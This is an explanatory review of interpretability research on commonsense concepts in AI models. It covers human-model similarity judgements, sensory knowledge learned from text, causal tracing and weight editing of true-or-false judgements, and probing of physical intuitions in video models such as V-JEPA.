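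Instruction training may give models more human-like concepts, or it may only make them better at answering the question, since the arrangements again come from answers. A few models also improved when tested before and after this training, which rules out some other differences between models but doesn't show which explanation is right. Measuring the hidden states before and after training would distinguish between them. The study is also correlational, as Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge, and they suggest training models that differ in one ingredient at a time.

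Their results show that a more capable model does not always judge similarity more like people do. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests, and the simple FastText word vectors matched people notably well.

### Whether text is enough for sensory knowledge

People learn about flowers partly by seeing, smelling and touching them, while a language model learns about them only from descriptions. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, tested how much this difference matters, using 4,442 words that people had rated in earlier research. Some ratings concerned emotion, size or how easy a thing is to picture, and others concerned how much people experience it through each sense or through actions with each part of the body. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions as the human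 raters and correlated the models' ratings with the human averages.

| Aspect rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and actions (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both matched people less well on senses and actions. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, improved on GPT-3.5 most in aspects related to vision. The images may have supplied what text had left out, but the two models differed in other ways too. GPT-3.5 had far more room to improve on how easy a thing is to picture than on how good or bad it is, where its correlation with people was already above 0.90.

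The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added two Google models, the text-only PaLM and the multimodal Gemini. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory aspects, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on actions. GPT-4 was the model in all six of those sense and action comparisons. The link between visual training and improvement on visual aspects was weaker for Google's models. The degree to which an aspect was visual explained 26% of the variation in their improvement, compared with 70% for OpenAI's models. The researchers suggest that models did worst on actions partly because people seldom describe them, which would be another case of reporting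 bias.

Later comparisons give mixed evidence on whether learning from images helps. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared Llama models with versions that had also learned from images, giving both only text. The multimodal versions' concreteness ratings for words were closer to people's. This is a better-controlled test than comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, because the models in each pair share a text model. However, *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that three multimodal models, including GPT-4o, did no better than the others at rating how strongly people experience things through sight. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025), which compared models on the attributes of THINGS objects, found that all the good models were highly correlated with one another, whether they had learned from images or text. Enough data of either kind may therefore lead to much of the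 same knowledge.

In the study by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, Llama's hidden states predicted people's choices worst when those choices depended on colour or texture. But the people had seen photographs, whereas the model had only definitions, and a definition of a mug doesn't give the colour of the mug in the picture. Part of the failure may therefore come from missing information about the particular object rather than from a lack of knowledge about colour. Bhalla and colleagues did find the order of the colours in the hidden states of a smaller Llama model.

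Text alone gives models a good deal of sensory knowledge, but they match people less closely on the senses than on emotion or size, and least closely on bodily action. Images help with some visual judgements, but there is no good reason yet to expect them to help with what it feels like to kick a ball, since photographs don't record that either.

### From similar judgements to shared understanding

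A person and an image network can make the same choice for different reasons. Given a tomato, an apple and a hammer, a person might leave out the hammer because the other two are food, while a network might leave it out because the other two are round and red. Given a tomato, a banana and a red ball, the person would leave out the ball, but the network would leave out the banana. Matching choices made for different reasons are a realistic worry with VGG-16, because many of its dimensions are visual. A high score over random triplets doesn't rule this out, since things of the same kind usually look alike too.

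Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, measured how much the representations in different vision models have in common. They reduced the hidden states of 162 models to 50 dimensions each and scored each dimension on how consistently it reappeared in the other models. A score of 1 means always, and 0 means no more than chance. The highest score was 0.54. The widely shared dimensions mostly represented categories, such as animals or food, while raters could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions correctly predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half.

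These results are some evidence that different networks learn the same concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. But the dimensions found in only one model contributed just as much to its similarities between images as the shared dimensions did. Two networks can therefore represent animals and food similarly while much of what determines their similarity judgements differs.

Agreement also has several possible causes. Some researchers take it as a sign that networks are converging on the structure of reality, a view called the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Ramidi and Scharp accept that systems trained separately on text, images and other data share a good deal of structure, but reject this conclusion. The shared structure might come from the algorithms, from how human brains process information, or from the fact that all the data come from people living on Earth. This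 objection is reasonable, but it matters less for commonsense knowledge, which is about human surroundings anyway.

A more practical problem is that an average over ordinary objects can hide complete failure on a few. Suppose a model did as well as possible on every triplet except those containing any of 20 particular objects, where it guessed. Only 3.2% of random triplets from THINGS contain one of the 20, so its score would fall from 67.7% to about 66.6%, a drop about as large as the uncertainty in the highest possible score. Studdiford and colleagues found that models matched people better on objects that were typical of their category, and worse on words with several meanings. But they tested only real-world kinds of object, such as lions and banjos, so the result only hints at what would happen with a mug that has no bottom or a chair made of ice.

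Agreement on one task may not carry over to another either. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared the concepts that people and language models revealed when they listed properties of 30 things and when they judged which were most alike. It concluded that people's concepts were consistent across the two tasks but the models' were not.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a similar contrast in 21 newer models, but for abstract concepts such as justice. When asked to rate words on aspects such as emotion, the best models correlated with people to within about 0.1 of how well people correlate with one another. When asked to list whatever came to mind, the models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's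 above 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and learning from images didn't close the gap. Steering two Gemma 3 models along sparse autoencoder features for feelings, social life or the senses made them list more properties of that kind. So the models contained the relevant information and could use it, but didn't use it as people do when answering freely.

A model could agree perfectly with people about which objects are similar and still lack much of what people know about them. For example, it could place ice close to snow and far from fire without representing what any of them does to a drink. Researchers could make the comparison more demanding by choosing triplets for which the model's dimensions and people's dimensions predict different answers, including triplets with damaged or unfamiliar objects. They could then change the model's hidden states along one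 dimension, such as being alive, and check whether its answers about breathing, eating and dying also change.

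## Locating and editing commonsense judgements in the weights

Unlike steering, editing a model's weights has a lasting effect on its output. Researchers usually first look for the hidden states on which an answer depends, then rewrite the MLP weights nearby. When the edit works, many take it as evidence that the model had stored the knowledge in those weights. Others disagree, and most of the debate concerns encyclopaedic facts, which are easier to trace than commonsense knowledge.

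### Causal tracing

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing* in 2022 to find where language models recall facts. It is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on the same text:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the text normally. The researcher saves every hidden state and notes the probability of the right answer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial hidden states of some words, such as the subject. The probability of the right answer usually falls.
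3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

Suppose a model has to label "Soil absorbs oil" as true or false. It gives "True" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.30 when there is noise on "soil". Restoring the hidden state for "soil" at layer 5 raises the probability to 0.65. The two standard measures are then:

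total effect = clean − corrupted = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50

indirect effect = restored − corrupted = 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35

The total effect measures how much the answer depends on the noised word. The indirect effect measures how much of the loss this one hidden state can repair, here 70%. Researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer to map the indirect effects, then average these maps over many sentences. High values in early layers are more informative than those at the last token in the late layers, which are unsurprising because the model has almost finished computing its answer there.

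To find out whether a restored state works through the MLPs or through attention, researchers repeat the third run while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. If the indirect effect shrinks, the MLPs were responsible for the difference.

### How an edit rewrites an MLP

An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, *W*. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, describe a common interpretation in which the input to *W* is a *key*, **k**, and the output *W* **k** is the *value* that the MLP looks up for it. An edit makes *W* return a new value, **v**, for one key. To find **v**, the researcher adjusts the MLP's output at the chosen token until the model gives the desired answer. The ROME method, also by Meng and colleagues, then adds this matrix to *W*:

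Δ = (**v** − *W* **k**) **u**ᵀ / (**u**ᵀ **k**), where **u** = *C*⁻¹ **k**

*C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it helps to limit the damage to other knowledge. A toy example with two dimensions assumes that *C* has no effect, so **u** equals **k**. Let **k** be (2, 1), the old value (1, 1) and the desired value (1, 6). The difference between the values is (0, 5), and **u**ᵀ **k** is 5, so Δ has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The table shows the effect on three keys.

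| Key | Change in the value |
|---|---|
| (2, 1), the edited key | (0, 5) |
| (2, 0), a similar key | (0, 4) |
| (1, −2), a key at right angles | (0, 0) |

An edit to the weights also affects other inputs with similar keys, even if their meanings differ. A later method, MEMIT, can make thousands of edits at once and distributes them across several layers.

The division in the formula can also damage the model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose 50-fold. Earlier studies had found such collapses when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, which makes the denominator abnormal. Many everyday statements start this way, so ROME may be risky for editing them.

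### Editing true-or-false judgements

In 2023, Gupta and colleagues applied this approach, which earlier studies had tested only on encyclopaedic facts, to commonsense. They used true-or-false statements from two datasets, PEP3k (3,062 statements about physical events) and 20Q (5,096 statements from games of twenty questions). *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives examples from PEP3k, such as a chef baking a cookie (plausible) and a fish throwing an elephant (implausible). It adds that plausible but unusual events, such as a dentist breathing helium, are harder to recognise from patterns in text.

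At first, GPT-2 XL did little better than guessing at the task, with an accuracy of 51.3% on PEP3k and 51.9% on 20Q, and causal tracing found no clear pattern. The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 1,225 labelled statements from PEP3k or 2,006 from 20Q. Accuracy rose to 77.1% on PEP3k and 74.0% on 20Q, and causal tracing now showed strong effects in particular places.

Studies of encyclopaedic facts usually add noise to the subject and make edits at that position, because a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" largely determines the answer. Plausibility depends on the subject, verb and object together. For example, a tree can hit a ball and a child can kick one, but a tree can't kick a ball. Gupta and colleagues therefore traced and edited the subject, verb and object separately. On PEP3k, the indirect effect peaked at layer 5 of 48 for the subject and verb, and at layer 12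 for the object. For encyclopaedic facts, it tends to peak in the middle layers.

Researchers adapted MEMIT by using a validation set to choose the best word and range of layers to edit. They then used the same settings to correct the model's mistakes on new statements, and compared this with fine-tuning the model again on its mistakes.

| Method | PEP3k: F1 | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost | 20Q: F1 | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost |
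|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 76.5 | – | – | 75.8 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, stopped at its best point | 80.9 | 51% | 10% | 77.4 | 31% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning for a fixed time | 56.9 | 99% | 55% | 48.0 | 89% | 65% |
| Best edit | 91.9 | 88% | 7% | 88.1 | 77% | 8% |

The best edits beat the stronger form of fine-tuning by 10.97 points on PEP3k and 10.73 on 20Q. Fine-tuning had one advantage in this comparison, because the researchers stopped it when it scored highest on these same statements. But the 20Q result comes from editing the object. Editing the subject, which had scored highest on the validation set, beat fine-tuning by 9.10 points.

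A more important limitation is that both methods used the correct labels for the mistakes they were fixing. The scores show that editing can insert many corrections with little damage to other answers in the set, but not whether the model can apply a correction to anything else.

### What else changed

Gupta and colleagues tested this with four kinds of related statement, most of them written by GPT-3. If the model learns that soil absorbs oil, its judgements about unaffected neighbours, such as soil absorbing fire, should stay the same. Its judgements should become correct for the other three kinds: affected neighbours (which replace one word with a near-synonym), paraphrases, and statements that explain why the original is true or false. The table gives results for PEP3k, where editing the verb worked best. The first row shows how many judgements stayed the same, and the other rows show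 how many were correct.

| Test | Example | Before | Fine-tuning, stopped at its best point | Verb edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected neighbours | Soil absorbs fire | 100% | 77% | 58% |
| Affected, new subject | Dirt absorbs oil | 21% | 34% | 57% |
| Affected, new verb | Soil consumes oil | 23% | 38% | 34% |
| Affected, new object | Soil absorbs grease | 23% | 39% | 71% |
| Paraphrases | Dirt soaks up oil | 34% | 40% | 37% |
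| Reasoning | Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil | 31% | 56% | 31% |

The verb edit carried over fairly well when the verb stayed the same, but much less when a near-synonym replaced it. Subject and object edits had the same weakness, each scoring only 28% when the edited word changed. This is expected, because a different word at the edited position produces a different key. The verb edit also changed 42% of the judgements it should have left alone.

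The edited model scored 31.13% on reasoning, the same as before the edit. Fine-tuning scored higher, but every reasoning statement is true, so a model can raise its score by answering "True" more often. Gupta and colleagues describe the improvements from editing as balanced, which is too generous for this result. The object edit on 20Q was better. It left 84% of unaffected judgements unchanged and raised the paraphrase score from 34% to 48%, but raised the reasoning score only from 39% to 42%.

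### Knowledge or a learned answer format

In the study, tracing found a pattern only after fine-tuning. Tracing measures how far noise lowers the probability of the right answer and how much of this a clean hidden state restores. If a model's choice between "True" and "False" is near chance, noise can lower that probability only a little, which leaves little to restore. The missing pattern therefore doesn't show that the original GPT-2 XL had no knowledge of plausibility. The GPT-2 models that Hu and colleagues tested ranked the four modal categories correctly on average without any such fine-tuning.

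Fine-tuning may have trained the model to answer "True" or "False" using knowledge already in its weights. It may also have trained the model to recognize words that tend to occur in true statements. The first explanation probably accounts for much of the improvement, because one or two thousand statements cover very little of everyday life. In either case, the traced pattern comes from the fine-tuned model, so it is good evidence about where that model computes its answer but weak evidence about where the original model stored its knowledge.

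The same doubt applies to the edits, because the study scored only the choice between the two labels. An edit that changed what the model knows about soil should also make "oil" a more probable continuation of "Soil absorbs". Measuring that probability before and after the edit would help show whether the edit changed the model's knowledge or only its choice of label.

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in the opposite direction. They edited which word a model produces, then asked it to judge a statement containing that word. For example, they edited a model to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English (it was French), then asked it whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. The table shows results for MEMIT on a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5.

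| Dataset of facts | Produces the new answer | Judges the new statement true |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 37.3% |
| ZsRE | 96.5% | 48.8% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0% | 13.6% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 14.9% |

Edits made in one format thus often fail to carry over to another, at least for encyclopaedic facts, so Gupta and colleagues' edits may have changed only the labels.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested negation. After MEMIT edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the edited prompts from Multi-CounterFact. When the prompt ended in "is not", it still gave that answer 69.4% of the time. Even after an edit with the wording "is not English", the model usually answered "English" when the prompt left out "not". The researchers argue that such edits mostly link a name to a word, regardless of the words between them.

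They say that all nine methods they tested fail under negation on all four datasets, but this overstates the results, because on Wiki-CounterFact MEMIT's edits produced the new answer after "is not" only 6.2% of the time. Unedited language models also often mishandle negation, so the fairest comparison is with how an unedited model completes "is not" for facts it already knows.

Tracing an edited model doesn't show where the knowledge was stored before the edit either. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the tracing on corrected statements, the indirect effect at the verb was 0.468 after a verb edit and 0.200 after fine-tuning. They take this as support for the link between tracing and editing. But an edit that writes the answer into the verb's hidden state would produce this result wherever the knowledge had been before.

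An edited model can also produce the intended answer through a different process from the one it used before the edit. In one example, Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany, and checked which word ranked first in each layer's hidden state. "Germany" ranked first at layer 24, whereas before the edit "South", from "South Africa", had ranked first only at layer 42.

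### Whether a fact has its own neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a fact is stored in roughly two to five MLP neurons, which they called *knowledge neurons*. They identified these by how strongly each neuron affects the probability of the answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that".

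Silencing the plural neuron made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less probable. It also affected "scattered", which isn't a plural word but usually comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together. In the tests the researchers highlight, silencing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices, too few to support the idea that those neurons store the knowledge.

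Niu and colleagues also tested ROME on an everyday fact. They edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store patterns for producing words, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. The example better supports the narrower conclusion that the edit changed only part of what the model had learned from text, since GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for both wordings before the edit. Likewise, finding neurons for grammar shows that the method isn't specific to facts, but MLPs could still contain knowledge of the world.

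Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, checked whether different phrasings of a fact lead to the same neurons. Their consistency score is

consistency = neurons found for at least two phrasings ÷ neurons found for any phrasing

If three phrasings lead to neurons {A, B, C}, {A, D} and {E}, only A appears more than once among the five distinct neurons, so the score is 1/5 = 0.2. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the same 77% of facts counted as inconsistent under three different methods of finding the neurons. The exact share depends on the threshold the researchers chose, but even the facts they classed as consistent had an average score below 0.2.

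For inconsistent facts, an edit based on one phrasing may not carry over to others. Silencing the neurons found for one phrasing affected that phrasing in 34% of cases but other phrasings in only 4%. Silencing the neurons for all phrasings raised the effect on other phrasings to 40%, but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

Causal tracing has a similar problem. Benz and colleagues traced three sentences about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, and the peaks fell at layers 12, 16 and 20. They give only a handful of examples, which suggest a problem but don't show how common it is.

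Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are tied to the way a question is worded, which they call *query localisation*, and that attention selects which neurons to use. An editing method based on this idea did 8% and 9% better than two other methods at erasing facts from Llama 3. They still hold that particular neurons matter, but not that each fact has a fixed place. Their proposal would also help explain why Gupta and colleagues' edits often failed on paraphrases, though Chen and colleagues tested only encyclopaedic facts.

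### Whether tracing shows where to edit

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already got right. They traced each fact, then used ROME to edit it at various layers. At layer 6, where researchers normally edit this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

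ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from failures at the last layer, which makes the 94.7% figure less striking. Success at nearly every layer raises another problem for localisation, because an edit that works almost anywhere can't confirm where a fact was stored. The researchers also tried tasks such as erasing and strengthening facts, with four editing methods, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

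Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same weakness in work on truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 *attention heads*, the units that make up its attention layers. Steering at those heads made the model more truthful, while steering at random heads usually didn't, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, and found that random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as training the whole model. A comparison with random locations is therefore fair only if the researcher optimises the edit at every location.

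Gupta and colleagues' commonsense results also show that the layer where tracing peaks may not be the best one to edit. For the object in PEP3k, tracing peaked at layer 12, but editing layers 3 to 5 worked best. The researchers had included these early layers in their search because tracing also showed a smaller peak near the start.

Hase and colleagues defend tracing by arguing that it shows where hidden states carry information during a run, which is different from showing where an edit will have the desired effect. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. They also credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject is important, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. Niu and colleagues accept the mismatch between tracing and editing but attribute it to the narrow focus on MLPs, and they expect a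 fuller account of the network to be more useful for editing.

Some newer results are more favourable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one, LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing effects had declined. These figures compare layers, while Hase and colleagues compared facts within a layer. Tracing could therefore identify a good layer on average without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

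In an experiment on Gemma 3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits at traced layers scored 75.0 on a detailed test of generalisation, compared with 70.9 for edits at the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3. This is modest support for localisation, because the last layers are a weak alternative, and Hase and colleagues also found that editing worked worst there. Researchers still use tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, traced 100 facts in each of six models to choose which layers to edit.

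Tracing is a reasonable way to narrow the search for a layer to edit, as long as researchers also try other layers. A successful edit should not count as further evidence that the knowledge was stored in that layer.

### Editing everyday knowledge in whole sentences

True-or-false labels leave out much of what people do with commonsense, such as predicting what someone will want next. *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) tried to edit answers of this kind. It built 15,600 items from ATOMIC, a database of everyday causes, effects and intentions. In one item, a person is about to get married, and the target answer is that they want to live happily ever after. The target answers average 16 tokens.

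Causal tracing normally uses the probability of a single word or name. For longer answers, the researchers had GPT-4 and Llama 3 rate how similar the model's text was to the target, and used the average rating instead. They also replaced "PersonX" with various names and kept only the locations that recurred across names, to separate general knowledge from anything the model associates with a particular name. They found effects in the early and middle MLP layers and in most attention layers, and concluded that commonsense is more dispersed than encyclopaedic facts. But a longer answer draws on more kinds of information, so answer length may account for some of the difference.

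For each input, their editing method selects the three layers that most change the direction of the last token's hidden state, without using tracing. It then edits both the MLP and attention weights in those layers. The table compares the method with PMET, the strongest existing method they tested.

| Model and method | Success on the edited prompt | Success on the related commonsense test |
|---|---|---|
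| GPT-J, PMET | 56.8 | 27.9 |
| GPT-J, new method | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, PMET | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, new method | 62.2 | 43.4 |

Both methods succeed far less often than ROME does on single encyclopaedic facts in GPT-J. This may be partly because GPT-4 scores the model's text against a single target answer. A model could lose marks for sensibly answering that someone about to get married might want to book a honeymoon, if the target answer was different. Gupta and colleagues had used true-or-false items to avoid this problem.

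The researchers also tested their method on GPT-J with parts of it removed. Removing the changes to attention weights lowered success on the edited prompt by only 1.8 points, while removing the changes to MLP weights lowered it by 41.5. This suggests that attention contributes little to the edit, although the paper calls it crucial and tracing had found effects in most attention layers. Choosing layers separately for each input mattered more for the related commonsense test, where success fell by 10.2 points without it.

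Researchers who only need a model to behave as if an everyday fact were different can put the new fact in the prompt. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) needed models that classed a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, to test whether the models' explanations matched their reasoning. For their main experiments, they put the altered facts in the prompt instead of editing the weights with MEMIT. They say MEMIT requires facts in a rigid template, is sensitive to its settings, and does worse than prompting when an answer takes several steps of reasoning.

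## Reading physical commonsense in video and vision-language models

Experiments on language models test physical commonsense through words, but people learn much of it by watching, and infants show some of it before they can talk. Like these infants, a model trained only on video can't answer questions, so researchers borrow a test from infant psychology. They show the model an impossible event and measure its reaction, then use probes and interventions to find out what the network computes as it processes such events.

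### Prediction error as surprise

In a *violation-of-expectation* test, an infant watches two similar scenes, one of which breaks a physical rule. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both scenes, but in one it never reappears. If infants look longer at that scene, psychologists take this as a sign that they expected the ball to come out. Infants might also look longer simply because they prefer one of the scenes, so experimenters usually let them get used to similar scenes first.

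Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted the test for V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. During training, large blocks of each video are masked out. An encoder turns the visible parts into hidden states, and a predictor uses these to estimate the hidden states, not the pixels, of the missing parts. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the full video to produce the hidden states that the predictor is trained to match.

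For the test, the researchers gave V-JEPA a few frames and had it predict the hidden states for the frames that followed. They call the size of the error at time *t* the model's surprise:

surprise(*t*) = ‖predicted hidden states − actual hidden states‖₁

The bars mean adding up the differences between matching entries, ignoring their signs. Suppose the model predicts (2, 0, 1) for the moment when the ball should come out. If the ball does come out, and the actual hidden state is (1.8, 0.1, 1.1), the surprise is 0.4. If the ball stays missing, and the actual hidden state is (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), it is 2.6. The researchers repeat this from many starting points in each video:

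| Video | Surprise at four moments | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball reappears | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Ball stays missing | 0.5, 0.4, 2.6, 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.6 |

In a matched pair, the video with the higher average counts as the model's choice of the impossible one. The highest value works better for judging a single video, because a busy scene can have a high average even when nothing impossible happens.

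Unlike a probe, this test involves no training on labelled examples, so the model must have learned any regularity the test reveals from ordinary video. For each property, the researchers used whichever number of starting frames gave the best score, which favoured the models. With the same number for every property, V-JEPA's scores fell but stayed above chance.

### How V-JEPA scored

Garrido and colleagues used three sets of paired videos. Guessing would get 50% on each.

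| Test | Videos | What it covers | V-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | About 360, simulated | Objects persist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths | 98% |
| GRASP | About 4,000, simulated | Ten properties, including gravity, support and collisions | 66% |
| InfLevel-lab | About 4,000, filmed | Objects persist, fall when unsupported and don't pass through one another | 62% |

V-JEPA was the only model that did significantly better than untrained networks on all three. This comparison matters because some of the pairs contain giveaways. On GRASP's videos about support, for example, untrained networks averaged 58%.

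The average scores combine very different results for individual properties. Five smaller V-JEPA models averaged 98% on support and 75% on gravity in GRASP, but did not significantly beat untrained networks on colour changes, collisions or solid objects passing through one another. They also failed on gravity and solidity in InfLevel-lab, where the answer depends on an earlier clip that shows, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it could not use that information. It seems to have learned the behaviour of single objects much better than the interactions between objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the model may need to act on objects to learn about them.

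On IntPhys, the researchers also compared V-JEPA with people, using a private test set of 3,600 videos per property. The table gives error rates, which for single videos are the chance of ranking an impossible video as less surprising than a possible one.

| Property | V-JEPA, pairs | People, pairs | V-JEPA, single videos | People, single videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects persist | 0.3% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 24% |
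| Shape stays the same | 0.0% | 14.5% | 21.9% | 26% |
| Path is continuous | 0.1% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 38% |

These results do not show that V-JEPA understands objects better than people do. The human participants were online workers watching short simulated clips, and their 30% error rate surely reflects missed details more than doubt about whether objects can teleport. The single-video results are more informative than those from matched pairs, where small differences in surprise can decide the answer. On single videos, V-JEPA's errors rose sharply when the impossible event happened behind a screen, as people's did.

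A higher total prediction error also doesn't show which part of the video produced it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) therefore marks the region and the moments in which each violation becomes visible, and compares prediction errors only there. This is sensible, especially for filmed scenes, where the two videos in a pair can also differ in lighting.

### What the model needs in order to learn this

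Garrido and colleagues retrained V-JEPA with different data, sizes and masking to see which mattered. The source of the videos made a large difference. A model trained only on short clips of hand movements scored close to chance on IntPhys, while one trained on online tutorials did best. The amount of video mattered less, and a model trained on just 128 hours of tutorials still got over 70% of pairs right on every property. However, every training run processed the equivalent of about 30 years of video, so that model went through its 128 hours roughly 2,000 times. A small variety of scenes can therefore be enough to learn these properties, but infants don't learn from so much repetition.

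A model with 115 million weights scored over 85%, and larger ones did better. Masking random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about 5 points, compared with about 20 points for action recognition. Masking the end of every clip did slightly worse than the usual method, even though it makes training more like the test.

Garrido and colleagues use these results to argue against the need for *core knowledge*, the theory that humans have innate systems for reasoning about objects, space and number. V-JEPA has no built-in representation of objects, so the results show that a general learning method can acquire some of these expectations, but not that infants acquire them this way.

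The researchers also attribute V-JEPA's success to predicting hidden states. VideoMAE v2, which learns by reconstructing missing pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks. But the two models learned from different videos, and errors in predicting pixels may mostly reflect texture and lighting, so a model could represent an impossible event clearly without its pixel errors showing it. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to reconstruct pixels, froze it, and trained a second model to predict its hidden states. The second model also passed tests of intuitive physics. Predicting hidden states may therefore matter for this test, but those states can come from an encoder that learned by reconstructing pixels.

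### One third of the way through the network

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for physical information inside two video encoders, VideoMAE v2 and V-JEPA 2, which succeeded V-JEPA and was trained on more data. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all patches of a video and trained linear probes on these averages to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos. They also used probes with attention, which keep the patches separate.

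In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, jumped to about 85–95% roughly one third of the way through, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call the place where accuracy jumps the *Physics Emergence Zone*. The jump came at the same depth for objects that vanish, change shape or reverse course. The largest VideoMAE v2 encoder showed a similar transition, which confirms that a model trained on pixels can represent the difference even when its prediction errors barely reveal it. Smaller versions of VideoMAE v2 did not reliably show this transition.

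The decline towards the output matters in practice because researchers often take hidden states from the last layer. When Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer of V-JEPA 2 and repeated the surprise test, the middle layers gave the best results.

To find out which physical quantities the encoders represent, the researchers generated 392 videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, and another 280 in which it accelerated. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction reliably only from the transition onwards. Speed may be easier to read because a small part of the picture is enough to show how fast something changes.

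The representation of direction also became less tied to location. In the early layers, each patch held only part of the information about direction. After the transition, a probe could decode the direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on half of the frame also worked on the other half.

A jump at the same depth might reflect something that happens in every task, so Joseph and colleagues also tested counting objects, classifying images and recognising actions. None of these showed the jump, but telling normal videos from ones with shuffled frames did. The transition therefore seems to concern how a scene develops over time, which includes more than physics.

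### How the encoder represents direction

Many neurons in the MLPs near the transition respond most strongly to one direction of motion and gradually less to others. Joseph and colleagues described each neuron's activity by

activity = *a* + *b* cos θ + *c* sin θ

where θ is the ball's direction. A neuron with equal positive values of *b* and *c* responds most at 45°. The neurons' preferred directions cover the full circle, so together they form a ring, much as the days of the week lie around a loop in Llama. Neurons in the primate visual cortex have a similar arrangement.

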